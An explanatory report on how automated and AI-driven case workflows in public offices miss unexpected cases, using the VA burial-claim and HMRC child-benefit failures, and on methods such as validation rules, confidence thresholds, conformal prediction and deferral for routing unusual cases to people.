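# Automation complacency and unexpected cases in AI-driven case management

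## How AI-driven case workflows work and where people check them

A case is one person's or organisation's matter, such as a benefit claim, an insurance claim or a complaint, which an office follows from opening to closure. *Case Management Model and Notation* (2016), a software standard published by the industry consortium OMG, distinguishes cases from ordinary business processes. An ordinary process follows steps that somebody can write down in advance and repeat, while a case depends on how circumstances develop and on what a knowledgeable worker decides along the way. An office that automates its casework assumes that most of its cases will follow steps it can set in advance, and that it can identify the ones that won't.

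India's Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which holds workers' retirement savings, automatically settled about 35.2 million claims in the financial year 2025–26 up to 25 February, Outlook Money reported. India's Ministry of Labour and Employment describes the automatic processing of early withdrawals, for things like illness or a wedding, as "without any human involvement". By April 2026, nearly 74% of those claims went through that way, according to Asianet Newsable's *EPFO settles record 8.31 crore claims in FY 2025-26, says Mandaviya*. The US tax authority, the IRS, is more cautious. It is piloting an AI agent that would prepare fraud cases for its staff to decide, an official explained in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*.

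### One claim, from form to payment

Burial benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) are a useful example because the department's Office of Inspector General published a detailed review of the workflow, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025). When a veteran dies, the VA may pay allowances for the burial and plot and cover the cost of transporting the remains. In one claim from the review, highlighted by the trade publication MeriTalk, a surviving spouse applied for the burial and plot allowances, ticked "no" for transport, and enclosed an itemised funeral receipt that listed $735 in transport costs.

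A claim like this starts with the intake of a signed application form and supporting documents, such as a death certificate. Software then extracts data from these into fields that a computer can work with. If it can extract nothing from the form, or if a required item is missing, the system passes the claim to a claims processor. VA calls this "off-ramping", and in November 2024 it had 98 reasons for doing it. Off-ramping is a form of handover, which here means passing a case from the automated path to a person, with what that person needs to decide it.

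The arrival of the data then triggers the checks. A trigger is an event or date that starts an automated step without anyone requesting it. Some triggers don't even require an application. For example, VA can pay burial and plot allowances to an eligible surviving spouse based on records it already holds. Small differences in the data matter a lot at this stage. For a death unconnected with military service, the maximum burial allowance was $300 if the veteran died on 4 January 2023 and $893 if the death was a day later, so a misread digit in a date can cost a family almost $600.

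Rules then turn the fields into a decision on the burial and plot allowances. For transport, a person has to check the itemised statement because the software cannot validate it, and the system can detect this need only from the claimant's answer on the form. Only a "yes" or a blank is supposed to send the claim to a processor, if necessary after the system has settled the other allowances. The spouse ticked "no", so no rule directs anyone to the receipt in the file. The system generates a letter, the payment for the other allowances goes out, and the case looks finished.

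VA's own manual had conflicting rules on whether it should have paid the $735. One passage allowed a funeral bill to count as a claim for transport, but another required staff to deny transport whenever the form had a "no" on it. VA told the inspectors that it could not pay in such cases, then issued a clarification in December 2024 under which a bill that arrives with the form may count. Sometimes an automated result can't be called wrong because nobody has settled what the right result is.

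Offices tolerate these problems because automation saves a lot of time. VA reported that average processing time fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 days by June 2023. The inspectors repeated these figures but did not verify them.

### Rules, models and agents fail differently

Every workflow has design limits, the range of cases for which people built and tested its rules, data and models. Different types of software handle cases outside that range differently.

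A fixed rule is a written instruction to take a certain action when a form contains a certain entry. If the rule's assumptions stop holding, the system keeps applying it in the same way to every claim. In January 2021 the United States enacted a law that widened eligibility for burial transport from 5 January 2023. VA began requesting an update to its system in August 2022, but its benefits staff didn't understand the full extent of the change until the department's lawyers pointed it out in March 2023, and the system had no rule for handing the affected claims over to staff until that August. VA OIG examined a random sample of 150 automated claims from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, representing about 12,500 such claims between January 2023 and March 2024. In an estimated 4,000 of them, the system had denied transport prematurely, although the claimant had asked for it and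 supplied the evidence. In about 4,700, the letter contained no decision on transport. The same system handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, so anyone who checked only those would have thought it was working fairly well.

Such errors are easier to trace because they follow a pattern. Once VA knew which rule was missing and for how long, it could list the roughly 5,600 claims that might have been affected and have staff review them. VA had corrected the premature denials before the inspectors drew their sample.

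Errors are harder to trace in a predictive model than in a rule-based system. A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to compute a score, such as the likelihood that a tax return is fraudulent. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to pick out anomalous returns, which it then sorts into groups and compares with other data. If a return is unlike anything in the past data, an ordinary model still gives it a score in the same format as any other. The error also varies from case to case, depending on which past cases the new one resembles, so there is no missing rule that reviewers could use to work out who was affected.

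An AI agent is a language-model system that chooses and carries out steps in a case by using software tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers any software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how vendors of older workflow software have added ready-made blocks that call an agent to draft replies to e-mails, summarise incoming messages or route them to the right member of staff. In the IRS pilot, the agent would handle more of the case. It would review and summarise the taxpayer's reply, build the case and pass it to an employee for a decision.

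When an agent meets a case nobody planned for, it still takes some next step, sensible or not, even if no rule covers the case. With the burial claim, it might connect the receipt with the "no" and draft a question to the spouse, which VA's rules could not do. Or it might write a fluent summary that leaves out the receipt. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agentic AI is ready for his agency's work but is "nondeterministic" and can do things "you may not expect", as MeriTalk reported. The same input can lead to different steps at different times, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for a rule. Peltier's answer was to keep testing and to keep sampling real work after launch.

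### Where the person stands

People can have one of three roles in such a workflow. They can decide every case themselves, with software preparing the cases, approve or send back decisions that the system proposes, or see only the cases that the system hands over.

VA disability claims are an example of people deciding every case, at least according to the department. About 600,000 claims were pending when Congress held a hearing on them in July 2026, and 80% of those were still at the evidence-gathering stage. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told the hearing that a trained employee decides every claim and that AI only supports the decision. It also reports that Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said the tools often produce incorrect information and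 leave examiners feeling like unpaid software testers. Both statements can be true, because an employee who decides every case may still rely on a file that software assembled and that may be incomplete.

When a reviewer's role is to approve the system's proposals, the system does the work up to and including a draft decision, and nothing goes out until the reviewer agrees. The reviewer starts with the system's answer and can accept it with one click, but has to open the file to disagree.

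The burial workflow and the Indian provident fund work on handover alone, as do the US survivors' claims that VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found the system could grant from end to end. Small offices can build the same arrangement with off-the-shelf parts. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows on the automation platform n8n, includes one that tracks invoice payments. Software first turns the uploaded invoice into text, a language model extracts the details from the text, and the workflow messages a person and waits for a decision only when the case is ambiguous. The model never works on the invoice itself, so a mistake in the first conversion reaches it as if it were fact, and need not look ambiguous at all. Across the workflows in the study, model outputs mostly flowed straight into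 actions, with no explicit human review in between. (The evidence is the workflow files, which show how the parts connect but can't show how much the model decides on real inputs.)

The person's position in the workflow is a choice. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. They rank autonomy in five levels by the user's role, which is operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the framework's approver as someone who has to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. This is the handover position in this report, and it involves much less work than agreeing to every decision.

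Handover works only when the system detects that it can't handle a case. Nobody in the office looks at the cases it fails to detect. The remaining staff get the difficult cases, with less routine practice to prepare them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

### Exceptions, silent errors and the people who miss them

An exception is a case or event that the normal path cannot handle correctly. It is expected if someone has prepared a path for it, and unexpected if not. A burial claim with "yes" under transport has been an expected exception since August 2023, when VA's system got a rule that sends such claims to a processor. Before that, it was unexpected, and the system treated it as ordinary work. A claim with "no" under transport but a transport receipt attached was also unexpected. VA had prepared for claimants who wanted transport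 money and for those who didn't, but had no path for a claimant whose form and paperwork disagreed.

Unexpected exceptions tend to produce silent errors, which are wrong results that look normal and raise no alarm. If the spouse was entitled to the $735, the outcome was a clear example. The letter was in the usual format, the allowances the spouse had asked for arrived, and a grieving person who had ticked "no" would have little reason to complain.

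In the claims that the inspectors sampled, automation completed the work. Suppose instead that VA had placed a reviewer before the payment step. The reviewer has approved several hundred burial proposals this month, nearly all of them correct, and approves this one without opening the receipt. That may be automation complacency, which means checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Light checking can be reasonable when a system seldom errs and little money is at stake, and one missed receipt doesn't prove that the reviewer was complacent.

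Or suppose the reviewer does open the receipt and sees the $735, but assumes there must be a good reason for the system's output. This is automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence supports. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought them together in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It describes complacency as occurring when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as often happens in casework.

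The resulting mistakes can be omission errors or commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation raised no alarm, as when the reviewer never looks for transport costs because they don't appear on the screen. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the screen shows a proposal to deny transport costs and the reviewer confirms it with the receipt in view. Setting the proposal aside is called an override.

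### An invented office

The table describes an invented office with invented figures, because real offices seldom publish enough to trace their errors through the whole process. The office combines two of the positions, with caseworkers deciding the cases that the system hands over and reviewers approving or sending back the proposals for all the others.

| Stage in the invented office | Cases a month | Made up of |
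|---|---|---|
| Cases that arrive | 10,000 | 9,700 ordinary, 300 outside the design limits |
| Cases that the system hands over | 1,000 | 800 ordinary, 200 outside the design limits |
| Proposals that reviewers see | 9,000 | 8,900 right, 100 wrong |
| Proposals that reviewers send back | 218 | 178 right, 40 wrong |
| Decisions that the office releases on the system's proposal | 8,782 | 8,722 right, 60 wrong |

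The arithmetic assumes that the system makes a wrong proposal for every unfamiliar case it fails to hand over and a right one for every ordinary case. Real systems get some ordinary cases wrong and some unfamiliar ones right by luck. The table also doesn't cover how well caseworkers decide the 1,000 cases the system hands over and the 218 that come back from review.

Prevalence, the share of items reaching a reviewer that are wrong, is 100 in 9,000, or about 1.1%. A reviewer who checks 30 proposals a day will see a wrong one roughly every third day. The catch rate, the share of wrong automated results that reviewers notice and stop, is 40 in 100. Most of the proposals that reviewers sent back were correct (178 of 218), but these were only 2% of all the correct proposals they saw.

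After review, 99.3% of the decisions the office releases are right. If reviewers approved everything unread, the figure would be 98.9%. A manager who watched only this figure could barely tell whether reviewers were checking the cases, even though their checks save 40 people a month from a wrong decision. Even with review, 60 of the 300 people whose cases fell outside the design limits receive a wrong decision that looks like everyone else's.

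## Listing the cases a workflow was not built for

An office that wants fewer silent errors can begin by working out which cases its workflow can't handle. Since the 1990s, workflow researchers have separated cases that are easy to think of in advance from those that aren't. Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, trace the distinction to Eder and Liebhart's *Workflow Recovery* (1996), which listed four types of trouble. Two are technical: basic failures, such as a network outage, and application failures, where a program the workflow calls can't handle its input. The other two are expected and unexpected exceptions.

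*Workflow Recovery Framework for Exception Handling*, by Mourão and Antunes, distinguishes expected exceptions from unexpected ones. For a car rental company, a customer's accident is an expected exception. The company doesn't know which cars will crash, but it knows that some will, so it can decide in advance what to do about a crashed car's next bookings. Unexpected exceptions arise when the workflow's model of the work doesn't match the work itself, for instance because the rules have changed or an important client needs its orders processed differently.

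If designers anticipate a case but build no path for it, the claimant is no better off, because the software handles the case just like one they never imagined.

### Why the list is never complete

Russell and colleagues point out that designers can write a handling routine only for a type of exception they expect. Their catalogue of such routines assumes that the system detects an exception, and its type, as soon as the exception occurs. Neither was true of the burial claim with the overlooked transport receipt.

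One obstacle is that conditions change after designers finish a workflow. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied a large electronics manufacturer that processed about 100,000 orders a year. When the company's software was new, it correctly assigned each component of an order to a factory. Then the company opened some factories, merged others, and changed its rules for assigning work. Updating the software meant restructuring it, so in the meantime staff checked every line of every order for wrong factories. Every order needed some manual work, and 8% still left the process with an uncaught exception. These roughly 8,000 orders a year caused trouble later, in the factory or at the customer's site. The study counts foreseen and unforeseen exceptions together.

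Cases are also hard to list because circumstances combine. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 possible cases, and twenty give more than a million. Most of these combinations are harmless or never occur, but designers can't find the harmful ones by considering each circumstance separately.

Covering every case also takes more work than it is worth. The manufacturer's policy was to put an expert system into use only if it covered at least 95% of orders, but it accepted 80% for large, complicated products. This is sensible as long as the remaining orders go to a person.

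### What happens when a case doesn't fit

Mourão and Antunes write that an unexpected exception usually halts the process until a person steps in. In casework, the workflow may instead loop, force the case into the nearest category or finish with an unreported error, all of which are worse than halting.

Suppose a self-employed claimant has no payslip to send. If the payslip is compulsory, the workflow may stop. Or it may write to her for the payslip, receive a letter explaining that there isn't one, find the payslip still missing and write again. A designer can prevent this loop by filling missing values with a default. But if a blank for weekly earnings becomes zero, the rules treat her as having no income, and the workflow finishes without flagging the mistake because a zero the software supplied looks the same as one the claimant typed.

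Some circumstances fit none of the categories on a form. If the only options are living alone and living with a partner, someone whose partner has just moved into a care home fits neither. The claimant picks whichever seems closer, and the workflow continues with the case in the wrong category. Stricter forms can make this worse. Salespeople at the company Strong and Miller studied often submitted orders before the customer had settled the details. Strong and Miller expected that if the company enforced its ban on incomplete orders, the salespeople would enter wrong details and change them later.

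A rule can also be based on a wrong assumption about what a record shows. Passenger information that an airline sends before take-off shows who intended to fly. A rule that uses it as a list of people who flew will wrongly count anyone who stayed at home, without flagging an error.

When the law changes and nobody updates the rule in a workflow, the workflow still applies the old law and finishes without flagging the error, as happened with the US burial claims.

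Sometimes two triggers each work as designed but do harm together. Say a tenant reports a new address in the week her annual review is due. One trigger sends the review form to the old address in the morning, and another updates the address that night. A month later the system closes her claim because she didn't reply, which is a silent error. Triggers can also form a loop. If two databases hold her address and each corrects the other from its own copy, the old address keeps coming back.

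An AI agent can carry on when missing information would stop a fixed rule. Suppose it has to check whether a complaint arrived in time, but the file doesn't show when the claimant received the decision. The agent takes the date on the letter, adds two days for the post and reports that the complaint is late. The estimate is plausible but wrong, because the letter went out a week after its date. Unless the agent marks the date as an estimate, the workflow finishes with no warning of the error and a convincing explanation for the result.

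### How HMRC stopped child benefit for people who hadn't left

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some families move abroad without telling HMRC, which may not hear from a family between the first claim and the child's 16th birthday. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families.

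The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, matched child benefit claimants against passenger information from airlines and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC then opened an enquiry, stopped the payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. This relied on the assumptions that people on a passenger list had flown, that those who returned did so by air, and that a long gap in the records meant somebody had probably moved away. HMRC knew these assumptions were shaky, because the Home Office had advised it that the data couldn't establish residence without further enquiries.

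In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff therefore first checked PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. If a claimant still seemed to be working in the UK, HMRC dropped the match and kept paying. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches it investigated. HMRC stopped payments in the other 3,656 cases, but 1,411 of those claimants, almost two in five, turned out to be eligible.

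At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use weren't available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC had known about cancelled trips since before the pilot, and had planned to use the PAYE check to handle them for employees. Without the check at the start, HMRC could no longer spot these cases before stopping payments.

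The rollout also used data going back five years, whereas the pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months. No one at HMRC had decided on this change. The proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC discovered the change only after the rollout had begun.

The rollout started in August 2025, and its assumptions did not fit many ordinary journeys. People who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country. So could people who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the match used only flights. Residents of Northern Ireland, about 800 of whom were in the rollout, could fly out from there, return through Ireland and cross the land border. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to somebody else. The five-year window also made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence.

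The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness, and who received a letter from HMRC two years later. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. HMRC told him it had no record of his return. Both trips were too old for the pilot's 12-month window.

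HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made the decision to suspend payments. But the checks that remained at the start, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad, could not show that a traveller had come home.

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as more claimants phoned and the press and MPs took up the matter. Complaints about child benefit as a whole hadn't risen. In the week beginning 20 October it still opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped opening new ones only at the end of the month. By then it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office counted the outcomes as of April 2026, using HMRC data that nobody had audited:

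| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the PAYE check that HMRC brought back | 5,327 | 22% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

On this count, HMRC wrongly stopped payments to 14,156 claimants, or 59%. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently excluding those whom the PAYE check cleared. An earlier HMRC figure, reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, was about 17,000. The true number could be lower or higher. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

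The missing check accounts for only part of the damage. When HMRC brought back a simplified version, it cleared 5,327 of the 14,156, or 38%. An early check would probably have spared more, since some employees had already proved their eligibility in other ways. But PAYE doesn't cover parents who are self-employed or out of work.

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. It restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different design. The match now includes sea and rail crossings. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence, checks PAYE first, and gives everyone a month to reply before it suspends a payment. Most of these changes provide for exceptions that the first rollout treated as evidence of emigration.

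### Working one rule through

A team can look for such exceptions before launch by writing down, for every rule and trigger, what has to be true for the result to be right, what happens if that is false, and which check would catch the mistake. Whatever HMRC's reason for moving the PAYE check, such a list would have shown that it was the main protection against a false travel match.

Under its new scheme, HMRC suspends a claimant's payment if they don't answer the first letter within a month. The table lists some of this rule's assumptions and how they could fail. These failures are possibilities, not findings about HMRC.

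| The rule assumes that | This is false if | What the workflow does |
|---|---|---|
| The letter arrived | The family has moved within the UK | Stops the payment, which may be the first the family hears of it |
| The office knows about every reply it has received | The reply is in a scanning queue or somebody else's file | Stops the payment although the answer is in the building |
| A month is long enough | The claimant is in hospital or waiting for bank statements | Stops the payment until the evidence arrives |
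| Silence suggests that the claimant has left | The claimant is ill or can't read the letter | Stops the payment, and a month later ends the entitlement |

The workflow does not detect anything unusual in these cases, so it handles each one as if the person had emigrated. HMRC has some protection against this because it used follow-up calls and texts while it kept the number of new cases low. If it drops the calls when the numbers grow, it should know which assumptions will go unchecked.

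Next, the team takes old cases that staff handled by hand and runs them through the new rule with letters and payments switched off. It then examines every case in which the rule's result differs from the staff's decision. HMRC has many cases it could use, including those of the claimants it cleared and of 507 others whom it first judged ineligible but whose cases it reopened when they asked it to reconsider. Any who had only replied late would help show how often silence is misleading. Russell and colleagues mention attempts to find past exceptions by mining workflow logs, which could speed up the search, although a log contains only what the system recorded.

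Staff workarounds are another source, because a workaround often means somebody has already found a false assumption. Strong and Miller cite a company where engineers entered "incorrect" parameters to make the software give correct results. At the manufacturer they studied, official policy was to process orders first come, first served, but staff knew from experience which customers were important enough to jump the queue, and none of this was in the manual. The researchers learned how the work was really done by interviewing staff repeatedly, observing the process for eight working days and having experts walk them through sample orders. For the one-month rule, a team would ask caseworkers when they hold back a suspension and how they know to do so.

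The team should also ask whether a workaround is still needed. Strong and Miller found staff still doing extra checks on orders from one sales region after the problem that had prompted the checks had disappeared.

The last step is to draw the chain of later triggers. After suspending a payment, HMRC waits another month. If there is still no reply, it ends the entitlement and calculates any debt from past overpayments. A lost letter can therefore lead to a demand for money in little more than two months, even if nobody makes another mistake. The drawing should show where an error is still easy to undo and whether a person looks at the case at that point. If another organisation uses the result, the drawing should also include what happens there.

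### What the procedure will miss

People can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making. HMRC's team could have listed "the data covers 12 months" and checked the oldest trip in the file, but only if somebody had thought the period might change. A list also goes out of date, so the team has to revisit it when the law, the data or the staff change.

Replaying old cases doesn't help if the staff got them wrong. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance because its guidance was flawed. Its review of 200,000 cases will take around two years. An automated rule with the same flaw would have passed a test against decisions that followed this guidance.

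A team also cannot test every combination of assumptions. Thirty assumptions make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. It makes sense to start with the pairs that use the same data or can be triggered in the same week, but this leaves most combinations untested.

Unexpected cases are even harder to list for AI agents, because agents choose some of their steps during the case. A team can list the assumptions behind an agent's instructions and tools, but it can't list those behind every step the agent might take. It can forbid certain steps, such as filling in a missing date without marking it as an estimate, but this again covers only the steps somebody has thought of.

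## Making the system recognise an unfamiliar case

Nobody can list every exception before launch, so a workflow also needs a way to detect during processing that a case is outside its design limits. Methods range from simple checks on a form to models trained to leave some decisions to people. Each relies on a different sign of trouble and misses cases that don't show it.

### Validation rules

A validation rule checks the data in a case against a condition and stops the case if the condition fails. It can require a field, limit a value to a range or compare two fields. For the burial claim with the overlooked receipt, the rule could hand the case over if the form has a "no" under transport and the receipt lists a transport cost. Staff can read and test such a rule, and it gives the same result every time.

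But it only catches contradictions that somebody anticipated, and only if software has extracted both pieces of data. It also lets through any wrong value that looks plausible, such as a zero that replaces a missing earnings figure.

### Confidence thresholds

Many models produce a probability for each possible answer. An office can treat the highest probability as the model's confidence, $\hat p$, and send a case to a person whenever $\hat p$ falls below a threshold.

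DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Handing a case over costs $c_\ell$ in staff time, and a wrong result costs $c_w$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting its answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$. Handing over is cheaper when this exceeds $c_\ell$, so the best threshold is

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as a handover, the office should hand over every case in which the system's confidence is below 75%. If an error is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%. Both thresholds assume that the person who receives the case always gets it right.

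It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level: $P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p$, where $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. If a model is overconfident by ten percentage points, a threshold of 75% lets through cases that the model has only a 65% chance of getting right.

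Staff can check calibration on past cases, but the result is an average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 proposals a confidence of 99%, and 990 of them are right. Its calibration at that level is perfect, even if all ten errors concern people whose partner has just moved into a care home. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar problem when they inferred language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models escalated. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

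A model can even be most confident about a kind of case it has never seen. Its confidence often depends on how far a case is from the boundary between two answers, whether or not there were any past cases nearby. Take an invented model that uses weekly earnings, $x$, to estimate whether someone qualifies for a low-income benefit:

$$P(\text{qualifies}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(x-300)/50}}$$

The estimate is 50% for someone who earns £300, 88% for £200 and 98% for £100. All the past claimants earned between £0 and £500. Now a self-employed claimant reports a loss of £400. The formula gives her more than 99.9999%, higher than for any past claimant, although the model has no example of how the office treats losses. More complex models have more complicated boundaries, but if they choose from a fixed list of answers, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so some answer will be ranked highest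 even if none fits.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Researchers call it selective prediction when a model answers some cases and declines the rest. They judge it by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and the selective error rate is the share of accepted cases it gets wrong. If $g(x)$ is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for one that goes to a person, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective error} = P(\hat y \neq y \mid g(x)=1).$$

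A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually the error rate too. The table shows the effect for the invented office from the first section, which receives 10,000 cases a month, 300 of them unfamiliar. The calculation assumes 45 minutes to decide a handed-over case and 15 to check a proposal, and excludes the extra work on proposals that reviewers send back.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
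|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases handed over | 800 | 2,730 |
| Unfamiliar cases handed over | 200 | 270 |
| Proposals that reviewers see | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong proposals among them | 100 | 30 |
| Coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Selective error rate | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Hours spent deciding handed-over cases | 750 | 2,250 |
| Hours spent checking proposals | 2,250 | 1,750 |
| Total hours | 3,000 | 4,000 |

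The stricter setting takes another 1,000 hours of work a month, or almost seven full-time staff. It removes 70 wrong proposals, but reviewers who catch 40% of errors would have stopped 28 of those anyway. So the office prevents 42 wrong decisions, at about 24 hours of work each. This estimate is optimistic, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors once errors become rarer.

Whether the work is worth doing depends on the stakes. Twenty-four hours is a lot to spend on correcting a £20 payment, but not on preventing an eviction.

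The returns also diminish quickly. One in five of the first 1,000 handovers was unfamiliar, but only about one in 29 of the next 2,000. The 30 remaining unfamiliar cases scored above a threshold that 2,730 ordinary cases fell below, so raising it again could add a lot of ordinary work before it catches them. A real office would also have to estimate its error rate from past cases with known answers, which won't include a new kind of case.

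### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. The office takes $n$ past cases with known answers that it did not use to train the model. It scores each by how little probability the model gave to the right answer, $s_i = 1-\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$. Then it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses it will tolerate. Call this score $\hat q$. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores no worse:

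$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1-\hat p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 999 past cases and a tolerance of 5%, $\hat q$ is the 950th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a claim has 55% for "pay" and 40% for "refuse", the set includes both answers, so the office hands the claim over. A claim with 96% for "pay" has only that answer in its set and can go ahead.

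The guarantee is that $P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1-\alpha$. It holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but only if the new case and the past ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of cases. A change in the law can make that condition false overnight.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers all cases taken together. In the invented office, 3% of cases are unfamiliar. With a tolerance of 5%, the system could miss the right answer in every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases with only one answer in the set, which are the ones the office would let through.

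### Measuring how unusual a case is

An office can also measure how much a case differs from the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. If the past claimants in the earnings example had average earnings of £250 with a standard deviation of £100, the claimant with a £400 loss is 6.5 standard deviations below the average. The system can pass her case to a person even though the model gives its answer a probability close to 100%.

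With several fields, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average past case and $\Sigma$ records how the fields vary together. It can pick out a 19-year-old with 40 years of pension contributions, even if there are plenty of 19-year-olds and plenty of people with 40 years of contributions. For letters and other documents, software can first turn the text into a list of numbers and then measure distances between the lists.

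The system can recognise an unfamiliar case only if the recorded data look unusual. In HMRC's data, the father who flew to Vienna looked just like somebody who had moved abroad. In the burial claim, the unusual detail was on a receipt that the system did not examine. When the law changes, claims may look the same as they did the day before.

The method also flags cases that are unusual but harmless. A 104-year-old claimant is rare, but the ordinary rules may handle her claim well.

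### Models that learn to defer

The methods so far estimate how reliable the system is on a case, without considering whether a person would do any better. Learning to defer, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trace to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), takes both into account. Training adjusts the model's answer $f(x)$ together with a deferral rule $r(x)$, which is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if not. One version minimises the average of

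$$(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\big(\ell(h(x),y)+c\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of an error, $h(x)$ is the person's decision and $c$ is the cost of the person's time. If the model has a 20% chance of error on a case and staff have a 30% chance, the rule keeps the case, although a simple threshold might hand it over.

Training the rule requires many cases with both a person's decision and the right answer. The resulting rule also depends on who made those decisions. A rule trained on decisions by the experienced staff in HMRC's pilot could have sent the rollout's temporary staff cases they couldn't handle. If a kind of case isn't in the training data, the data provides no evidence of how well either the model or the staff would handle it.

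### Agents with different thresholds

With an AI agent, the language model that does the work often also decides whether to hand it over. The office then has no threshold to set, though the model still behaves as if it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate predictions were for each group of cases, then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. An office that switched from one to the other could see a sharp change in how many cases are handed over, even if its instructions stayed the same.

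Instructions can help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained a version of the small model Qwen3.5-9B to work out this trade-off. It got almost every decision right, but only when it received an accuracy figure, which unfamiliar cases don't come with. Without the figure, it generated its own and its score dropped to about 84%.

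### When the policy doesn't cover the request

The best-known tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench family, from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. An agent gets a written policy and software tools, and another language model plays the customer. The agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state. By 2026, leading models regularly scored above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

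The newer banking test is harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its 97 tasks, which require an agent to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5%, and even with the right documents supplied, no model passed more than 39.7%. By late 2026 the top score had doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking. Grok 4.6 followed with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Part of the gain may come from changes to the test, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer tasks and better grading in August.

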